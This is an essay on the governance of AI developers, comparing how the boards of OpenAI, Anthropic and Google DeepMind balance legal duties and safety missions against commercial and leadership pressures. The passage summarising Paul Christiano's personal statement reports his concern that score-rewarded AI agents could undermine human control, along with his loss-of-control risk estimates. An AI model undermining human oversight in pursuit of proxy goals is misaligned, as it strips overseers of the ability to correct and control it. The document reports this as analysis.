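# How AI Developers' Boards Weigh Safety Missions Against Commercial and Leadership Incentives

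## Boards, legal duties and declared missions at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are among the leading developers of artificial intelligence, each say they exist to benefit humanity. At two of them, a body other than the investors also has legal power over the board of directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company behind ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust") appoints a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. These boards still oversee businesses that need enormous sums of outside money, and they rely on executives for most of their information. What explains a board's decision to approve a risky product, dismiss its chief executive or agree to a change in its own powers?

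There are three main explanations for how AI companies' boards behave. The mission explanation is that a board's conduct follows mainly from the purpose to which the company has committed itself in law or in public. The incentive explanation is that it follows mainly from capital needs, personal stakes, staff equity and the power of executives. The information explanation is that it depends mostly on what the directors knew when they decided. All three factors can affect the same director at once, so the disagreement is about which matters most. Making progress on that question requires knowing what boards do, whom they legally serve and who can replace them.

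### What a board decides and what it leaves to others

Most of the relevant law is Delaware's, where both OpenAI and Anthropic incorporated. Under the central rule, given in the state's guide *The Delaware Way*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. Stockholders put up the money but do not run the company. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a legal guide on Stanford Law School's website, treats this as a cardinal precept, citing the 1984 Delaware case *Aronson v. Lewis*. A stockholder who thinks a product launch is reckless therefore cannot order the board to withdraw the product, and can only vote for other directors, sell the shares or sue.

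Most directors have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year, so they keep a short list of decisions for themselves. They appoint the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay and can dismiss them. They approve major transactions such as mergers, large share issues and a sale of the company, some of which also need a stockholder vote. They also oversee risk, often through a committee. Anthropic's board, for instance, has a safety and risk committee whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

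Nearly everything else falls to executives, who set budgets, hire staff, choose research projects and ship products. They can also decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the decision an outsider might most expect a board to make. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses the dangers of a new model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designated alternate makes that decision. The board can check it through the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which may require safety changes or halt a release. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, is less clear about who has the final say over a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit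 mandate to defer to the board.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its purpose.

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. Before they vote, they must inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available to them and consider those facts. In the best-known failure, the board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell the business after a twenty-minute oral presentation and about two hours of discussion. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found those directors grossly negligent. The state's legislature soon allowed companies to shield directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and most large companies have done so.

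The duty of loyalty forbids directors from using their position for private gain at the company's expense or knowingly acting against the company. Delaware courts also treat monitoring the company's risks in good faith as part of this duty. Directors' protection from damages does not cover breaches of loyalty.

Judges rarely second-guess directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court leaves a decision alone unless a plaintiff can overturn the presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a law-school text, distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterwards. Which test the court applies depends first on whether the directors were independent and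 disinterested, meaning that they had no financial stake in the outcome. If directors stand to gain personally from a deal, the court may drop the presumption and ask whether the price and the process were fair to the company. Courts apply a test of intermediate strictness to sales of control and takeover defences.

Courts look much harder at how directors reached a decision than at the decision itself, so legal duty alone seldom predicts what a board will decide. Suppose one board spends a month on the dangers of a new model, hears from its safety staff and votes to release it, while a second board with the same evidence votes to hold it back. A Delaware court would very probably let both decisions stand, as long as the directors had nothing personal at stake.

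### Whom directors serve and who can take them to court

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classifies as a traditional for-profit corporation. Directors of such a corporation serve the company and its stockholders. They can pay for safety research or turn down a profitable contract if they can connect the choice to the company's long-run value, and they can consider other people's interests as a means to that end.

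A stockholder in an ordinary Delaware corporation can sue over a breach of duty with a single share. Many such suits are derivative suits, in which the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Before filing a derivative suit, the stockholder must ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with stockholders, but the Delaware Code, in *Duties of directors* (2024), requires its directors to balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. The statute does not specify how to weigh or rank them. OpenAI Group's directors have an additional rule. Transformer's *What you need to know about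 the OpenAI restructure* reports a statement by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, that on safety and security issues they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

The intended beneficiaries of the public benefit cannot enforce the balance, because under the Delaware Code directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in it. Only stockholders can sue, and the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million.

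In practice, those two thresholds are very far apart. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 when it went public in November 2026, so about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million, are enough to bring a case at that price (Anthropic, 2026). Many investment funds and some individuals could afford that. OpenAI Group was not listed on a stock exchange when it took its present form in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued a 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% holding about $10 billion.

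The threshold applies only to suits about the balance, so a small stockholder who alleges self-dealing can still bring an ordinary claim. Plaintiffs who meet the threshold still face a standard in the PBC statute that is close to the business judgment rule. Directors satisfy their duty on the balance if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance.

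Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives the company's board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of a decision, such as whether to deploy a particular system, but does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders. The statute sets out what directors "shall" do, but this duty is close to a permission because only stockholders can enforce it, and they must do so before judges who defer to the board.

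The OpenAI Foundation is a charity with no stockholders, and its directors owe duties of care and loyalty to its charitable purpose. Nobody may take its surplus or assets for private benefit. Because it has no owners who could sue, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public. The attorney general can investigate a charity, sue to recover misused assets, ask a court to remove directors, and contest a major change in what the charity owns or does. Fellow directors can usually sue as well. Members of the public generally cannot, and they have no general means of forcing an attorney general to act.

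The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both oversee it. Both reviewed its 2025 restructuring, and California's attorney general set out conditions for not opposing the plan in a memorandum of understanding. The OpenAI Foundation can also sue if OpenAI Group's directors fail to balance interests as a public benefit corporation must, because its 26% stake at the restructuring was far above the 2% required to sue. However, it would have little need to sue directors it can replace.

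Anthropic also added a purpose trust, in which trustees hold property to carry out a stated purpose, whereas in an ordinary trust they hold it for particular people. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, the trust document or the law has to give someone else the right to enforce the purpose.

The property held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a special class of shares with the power to elect directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of Anthropic's prospectus, states that the shares give the trustees no economic rights. Directors elected by the Trust have the same duties as Anthropic's other directors, including the duty to balance stockholders' interests with other interests.

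### The missions as written

The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group share the mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence here means, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, a change critics have noticed. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind's mission, which Lévesque lists alongside the other two, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

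The mission statements of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in legal standing, though their wording is similar. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, so it is one of the interests its directors must balance. OpenAI's is both the purpose of a charity and the mission of a public benefit corporation, so it binds the directors of both. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its mission statement does not change what Alphabet's directors owe stockholders. Those directors could rewrite it without asking a court, an attorney general or a trustee.

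OpenAI's Charter, a separate statement of principles, has the boldest wording: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This describes the legal duty only loosely. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to a charitable purpose that refers to humanity, which is fairly close, but that duty gives no member of the public a right to sue.

None of these texts defines "benefit" or "responsible" precisely enough to settle a hard case. A director could quote any of them to support releasing a powerful medical model early because patients are waiting, or delaying it until the company understands its dangers.

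### Who chooses the directors

If the wording leaves directors this much room and the courts defer to them, much depends on who the directors are and who can remove them. The table shows the arrangements in December 2026, after Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026) and its new share structure took effect.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Who can remove them |
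| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group PBC | PBC under the control of a charity | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The Foundation, at any time |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC | The Trust elects four of seven; a general stockholder vote fills the other three seats, and the co-founders' company has 50.1% of that vote | The Trust removes its own four; the general vote decides on the other three |
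| Alphabet | Ordinary listed corporation | Stockholders elect all of them | Stockholders |

The entry for OpenAI needs a qualification because accounts differ on who can remove the commercial company's directors. Jennings described the Foundation as having the sole power to appoint and remove them. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that campaigned over the restructuring, interprets the arrangement as giving the nonprofit the sole right to hire directors but a "non-exclusive right" to fire them. If the group is right, someone other than the Foundation could also remove a director, though only the Foundation could name the replacement.

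Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, own the Founder LLC. With 50.1% of the vote, it can fill the three board seats outside the Trust's control even if every other voting stockholder objects. It cannot fill the Trust's four seats, although *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of them carries an additional approval requirement. According to KSL's report, once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting power has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year.

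Alphabet's stockholders do not have equal voting power either. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a class of shares with ten votes each, which has long given them a combined majority of the votes. An outside investor who wants a new director has to persuade at least one of them.

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, and also fills its own seats. The two boards largely overlap, so most of the people who appoint OpenAI Group's directors are themselves directors of OpenAI Group. When OpenAI set out the new structure, it listed eight Foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. All of them except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, were also to sit on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter attends that board's meetings as an observer without a vote, as does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The Foundation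 announced Christiano's appointment to its board in September 2026, and he also joined the SSC.

Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that the Trust has five positions, one of them vacant at the time of filing, and that the existing trustees fill them by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must first notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the Trust's hold on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", exempt from the usual requirement that the committee be independent.

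## The case that declared missions guide boards

People who think declared missions guide boards accept that company law by default steers directors towards stockholders. Anthropic argued this in 2023 when it announced its Trust. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic argued only that every means of holding directors to account favours stockholders, and left open whether directors may lawfully put anyone else first.

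Anthropic thinks this does limited harm at most companies, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over their terms. The general public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot charge it for the danger it creates. Anthropic expects AI's externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on outsiders, to be larger than any before, at a time when the law has not caught up. In its strongest form, the mission explanation therefore claims that founders can redesign the mechanisms that hold directors to account so that some of them push directors towards the mission, instead of relying on a sentence in a charter.

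### A duty that makes it lawful to give up profit

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the legal limits on an ordinary company's directors. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have weighed the effect on public debate against the price.

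That permission matters most to directors who already want to use it. It lets them reject the lawyer's warning that caution is illegal, but it doesn't stop directors who prefer the money from choosing it.

OpenAI Group's directors face a stricter rule than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC): they may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (MOU) puts that rule in the company's certificate of incorporation and also bars directors from considering "any other interest" apart from the mission on those issues. Suppose delaying a model by three months over a safety issue would cost $2 billion. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh that loss and decide against the delay because of it, but OpenAI Group's directors may not consider it. The MOU also requires anyone who sits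 on both OpenAI boards to take annual training on these duties from outside counsel and the commercial company's chief compliance officer.

OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", as the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out when it asked the company to publish the contract language. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rule covers, for example, a contract with the Pentagon.

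### Directors who answer to people with no stake

Anthropic did not think it was enough to permit directors to weigh the public interest, because PBC status gives the public no way to hold them accountable and does not change their incentives. The Trust is meant to fill that gap as "a different kind of stockholder", one that has votes but no financial interest in the share price. Trustees who gain nothing from the company's growth then choose a majority of the directors.

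John Morley of Yale Law School and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, explained the legal design in October 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They had helped draft it as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is not an independent assessment.

The Trust's purpose is similar to the company's. Trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects, so they may not ignore investors. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to that purpose, though the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of certain major board actions. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they regularly reconsider each other's membership.

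Two features protect the company from its trustees. First, the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, can go to court to enforce the Trust's purpose. This gives the clearest right to enforce the mission to the parties whose interests the Trust exists to offset. Second, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises over time. Morley and colleagues call this power a failsafe and justify it by the arrangement's novelty. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example.

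When OpenAI created its first commercial arm, it allowed only a minority of its directors to hold financial stakes in that arm (OpenAI, 2019). Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including any decision about payouts. The MOU's rule is looser because it requires only that a majority of OpenAI Group's directors be independent, and it lets the OpenAI Group board decide who counts as independent.

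Trustees with no financial stake have one less reason to favour growth, but whether they worry about dangerous models depends on who is chosen. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who then ran a research group on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, and the heads of two global health and development charities. Later choices have leaned towards public institutions. Anthropic announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and, in 2026, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, told Anthropic that "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" were the standard.

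In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees would probably notice poor management sooner than a misaligned model.

### Why Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board

Christiano has since moved from overseeing one company to overseeing the other. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment in September 2026, it said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he is to stay out of any OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

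Christiano (2026) gives his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he says these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He thinks AI may soon do AI research by itself, which could speed up progress enormously. He also thinks that current training, which rewards AI agents for high scores, could lead them to undermine human control in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with the score. In his view, the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

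He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that reaching an acceptable level of risk would take coordination within and between countries, but that a developer can do a good deal alone by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

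Christiano fits the description of a director chosen for the mission as well as anyone. He holds no OpenAI equity, as he confirmed in the discussion under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the copy of his statement on the forum LessWrong. But by a count in the same discussion, nine other members of his board also sit on OpenAI Group's board, where he has no vote. One commenter asked whether he had reason to believe that the board would be a meaningful check in practice. Another, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that the affiliation had led safety researchers, including the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". That objection applies to the whole practice of choosing directors for the mission, because selecting people for what they believe when they join does not control how the position later affects them. Christiano's own standard is a sensible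 answer, since it does not depend on anyone trusting him.

### The power to dismiss the chief executive

Executives make most of the decisions that matter for safety, so a mission-minded board needs some way to influence them. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust both have one, since the directors they choose can dismiss the chief executive. This power could work even when unused, because a chief executive who expects to be dismissed for hiding a danger may report it instead. But the threat is believable only if boards sometimes carry it out. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, although it soon reversed the decision.

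Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, found that only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the company's licensing agreement in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever holdings, and Unilever lost at least $20 billion in market value within months.

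Fried and Reiter present this as a warning, because the directors got the opposite of what they wanted. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors did no better in 2023, because Altman returned and the directors most concerned about safety left.

This judgement on results is hard to dispute. But the mission explanation is about why boards act, and Ben & Jerry's is rather good evidence for it, because nobody looking only at Unilever's profits would have predicted the directors' decision. The problem is that later directors learn from such defeats. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to back off when investors strongly object, because they do not want investors to remove them. A mission could stop influencing a board in this way even if its wording stayed the same.

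### A promise that is costly to break

In *Not-For-Profit Entrepreneurs*, the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer asked why a founder would choose a legal form that restricts the founder's own profits. Suppose customers care about an aspect of quality that they cannot write into a contract. Once they have paid, an owner who keeps the savings is tempted to cut that quality, and customers who foresee this will pay less or stay away. An owner who cannot keep the savings has less reason to cut quality, so customers, donors and staff have more reason to take part. Under some conditions, even an entirely selfish founder does better by choosing nonprofit status. A founder who also cares about quality can use that status to signal this concern.

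In an AI company, safety is the quality that nobody can fully specify. OpenAI's 2019 structure was close to the model. All investors and employees signed agreements stating, in a large purple box, that the company's obligation to its Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The structure also capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, with any excess going to the nonprofit. People who disliked those terms could invest or work elsewhere. Those who accepted them had fewer grounds for complaint if the board later chose safety over returns, and some would presumably object if it did not.

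Anthropic has made its promise to a much larger audience, the buyers in its public offering. On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, the company told them that its governance structure was "novel" and that it had to balance their financial interests against other people's. According to ABC News, the company has also promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for public benefit, and the founders say they will donate 80% of their wealth. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the shares. Such a discount would support the mission explanation, because investors learn something from a promise only if it costs the company money.

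The mechanism weakens as the sums grow, because a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars has to take the terms most investors want, while one that needs a few billion can look for investors who accept unusual terms. OpenAI reached that point as 2025 approached, and wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps.

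### When safety and profit point the same way

Both companies say their missions don't usually cost them money. Anthropic has described public benefit and commercial success as "often strongly synergistic" in its everyday decisions. Studying the safety of the most capable models requires having such models, which takes revenue, and a company can press its rivals to raise their standards only if it is a serious competitor. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. OpenAI says that its structure ensures that "the company's mission and commercial success advance together".

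Safety may well be good for business, since a reputation for safe products helps to sell them. But that makes the mission explanation much harder to test, because a mission-led board and a money-led board will then mostly do the same things. As an invented example, a mission-led board might approve 95% of routine product launches and a money-led board 99%, so an approval would give an observer almost no evidence of which kind of board it is. If the mission-led board would block a lucrative but dangerous model 60% of the time and the money-led board 10%, a single refusal would multiply the odds that a board is mission-led by six. It would take more than forty routine approvals to cancel that out.

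The argument also risks becoming impossible to disprove, because if revenue pays for safety research, then any step that raises revenue serves the mission. Anthropic's version avoids this, at least on paper. The company said that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and that the Trust was needed because of "the potential for extreme events". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point to ABC News, saying that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly".

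### Whether a vague mission can bind anyone

Critics reply that a mission to benefit humanity can justify whatever a board wants to do. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit governance at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that because neither OpenAI mission explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The wording of missions has also changed. In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase it dropped long ago. In its first certificate of incorporation, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement"; later versions use "long term benefit". Kreps adds that people in Silicon Valley can sincerely believe that whatever they are building is good for humanity.

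The best reply is that a mission does not have to decide hard cases by itself. Ordinary directors' duty to serve "the best interests of the corporation" is no more precise, yet it still rules out many things. A vague purpose can bind a board when it is joined to definite rules about who decides and which reasons they may use. OpenAI's MOU has both. It excludes stockholders' financial interests from safety decisions, and it lets the SSC halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Vagueness favors caution here, because the committee can act on a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. Fried, a critic of OpenAI's structure, thinks for similar reasons that dropping "safely" from the mission was "not that consequential".

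This rule addresses Ebrahim's worry about the wording better than it addresses Kreps's worry about the people. A director barred from mentioning revenue can still argue that OpenAI must release quickly or lose ground to a less careful rival, and may believe it. Outsiders would need to see what the directors considered, but the MOU promises the public only a report, at least once a year, on progress towards the mission.

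### What the mission explanation predicts

If missions guide boards, then boards should sometimes give up substantial revenue when they receive evidence of danger. The size of the loss matters because a board might accept a small one whether or not its mission guides it. It also matters that the board itself makes the decision, since executives may hold back a product because it is unfinished or because they fear lawsuits. The evidence has to reach the board because it cannot apply its mission to a danger that nobody has told it about.

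The closest public example comes from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more data, according to Not For Private Gain. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. A board committee made these decisions, as the theory requires, but the length of the delays, the reasons for them and their cost to OpenAI are not public. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee's authority, or that the delays cost the company very little.

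The prediction would fail if a board had clear evidence of a serious danger and approved a lucrative release without adequate safeguards, or if it kept finding that moving quickly served the mission whenever the most money was at stake.

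## The case that money and leadership guide boards

Supporters of the incentive explanation expect boards to fail that test, though they need not think that directors are dishonest or that mission statements are insincere. In their view, an AI company cannot operate without investors, engineers, chip suppliers and a capable chief executive, and any of these can hurt a company whose board puts safety ahead of growth. A charter that settles who votes cannot make people lend the company money or work for it.

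The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons from OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes two of them. A company serious about a social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", and even a creative structure will "struggle" to contain the profit motive. Tallarita allowed that a watertight design might be possible, but thought nobody had yet managed one. In November 2026, Frazier interviewed him about Anthropic's attempt for the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026). They discussed Anthropic's trustees, its share classes and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

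### Where "amoral drift" comes from

Tallarita calls this erosion "amoral drift", a term from a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They argued that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, including their moral preferences, and not only the market value of their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains Hart and Zingales's mechanism for the drift and credits Tallarita with first applying it to AI companies.

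The mechanism starts with a takeover bid. Suppose a company refuses to pollute, which lowers its profits, and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who would let it pollute offers $110. A shareholder with 100 of the company's billion shares gains $1,000 by selling, and that sale will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds. The shareholder therefore doesn't feel responsible for the pollution and sells, despite preferring a clean company. If enough others do the same, the bidder wins. Directors who expect this let the company pollute before anyone bids, so that they keep control. Hart and Zingales added that directors tend to believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so they can make the same change even when there is no bidder.

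They suggested defences including charter provisions, shares with unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have versions of all three. Nobody can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market while the Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote, and the law on public benefit corporations makes clear that directors don't have to maximise profit. If takeovers and legal misunderstanding were the only causes of drift, both companies would be fairly safe from it.

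*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI developers' boards are not safe from commercial pressure, because the companies' founders guarded against shareholders and overlooked workers and suppliers. Corporate reformers usually see workers and suppliers as needing protection from shareholders. At AI companies, many of them also have large stakes in future profits, which makes them "superstakeholders". They want much the same things as shareholders and can do more damage, because a research team or a supplier of advanced chips is harder to replace than an investor.

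### What investors can still withhold

Anthropic has warned ordinary investors that they may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. They also can't take back money they have already invested, but they can refuse to invest more or attach conditions to further investment. SoftBank set such a condition for OpenAI in 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion that would fall to $20 billion if the company failed to restructure by the end of the year.

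In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the conflict behind such terms: AI companies raise money from people who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. They think the danger to investors can explain why Anthropic adopted a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of stockholders remove the Trust.

Anthropic's finances make the threat look weak in the short run and strong in the long run. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It could therefore survive a year of angry investors. But it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, which is about six times its cash and twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion. It can pay those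 bills only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors provide more money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burned billions. A board that delays a model today may therefore be risking the growth that later payments depend on, though not next month's payroll.

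A stock market listing also lets investors punish a decision by selling. Anthropic loses no cash when one investor sells to another, but a lower share price reduces what it can raise from its next share issue and the value of its employees' shares. Jesse Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask to modify its 2025 restructuring agreement if its structure hurt a public offering. If he is right, a disappointing price would give OpenAI enough reason to ask for weaker safeguards, even if investors didn't demand them.

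### Staff who own shares

Skilled researchers can find work at a rival within days, and OpenAI's directors faced that threat in November 2023, when most of the staff said they might leave unless Altman returned. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also created a special class of shares that lets employees other than the co-founders vote, but on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

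*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a company worth about $1 trillion whose staff includes both effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and "IPO hopefuls". An engineer there with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000 if a delayed release lowered the share price by 5%, while one person's support for the delay would make almost no difference to the danger. Hart and Zingales's shareholder reasons the same way. But the engineer can also resign, and the board has to worry about that.

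Share ownership does not always push staff towards speed. Employees usually forfeit shares they have not yet earned when they leave, so joining a mass resignation is expensive. Employees who joined for the mission could also threaten to quit over a reckless release. Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Asking this may keep out some people who come only for the money, but it does less about the possibly harder case of people who join for the mission and then become rich.

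### Suppliers who are also lenders

An AI developer needs vast numbers of chips, and only a few companies can provide them. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* listed Anthropic's disclosed commitments in mid-2026: more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, up to $45 billion to SpaceX through May 2029, and an undisclosed sum to Google and the chip company Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity. Google and SpaceX also develop competing models.

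Some of these suppliers lend Anthropic money. Amazon put $8 billion into the company between 2023 and 2025 through notes convertible into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon has also promised a line of credit that opens in stages as it delivers computing capacity, so if its data centres run late, Anthropic gets both the capacity and the credit late. A separate financing company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt.

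OpenAI has similar arrangements. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said Nvidia was in effect backing "massive debt vehicles" for OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips in return. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that people who own no AI stocks would still suffer in a downturn.

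Suppliers have little direct power over Anthropic's board. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and a supplier with billions invested in Anthropic would hurt itself by cutting the company off. Having several suppliers also reduces each one's leverage. The pressure on the board comes mainly from how much Anthropic owes. If Anthropic pays SpaceX the full $45 billion evenly over three years, it owes $1.25 billion a month whether or not it releases anything. If the board holds back a model, the company still has revenue from older ones, but it is paying for capacity it ordered on the assumption of growth.

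### The fear that a rival will release first

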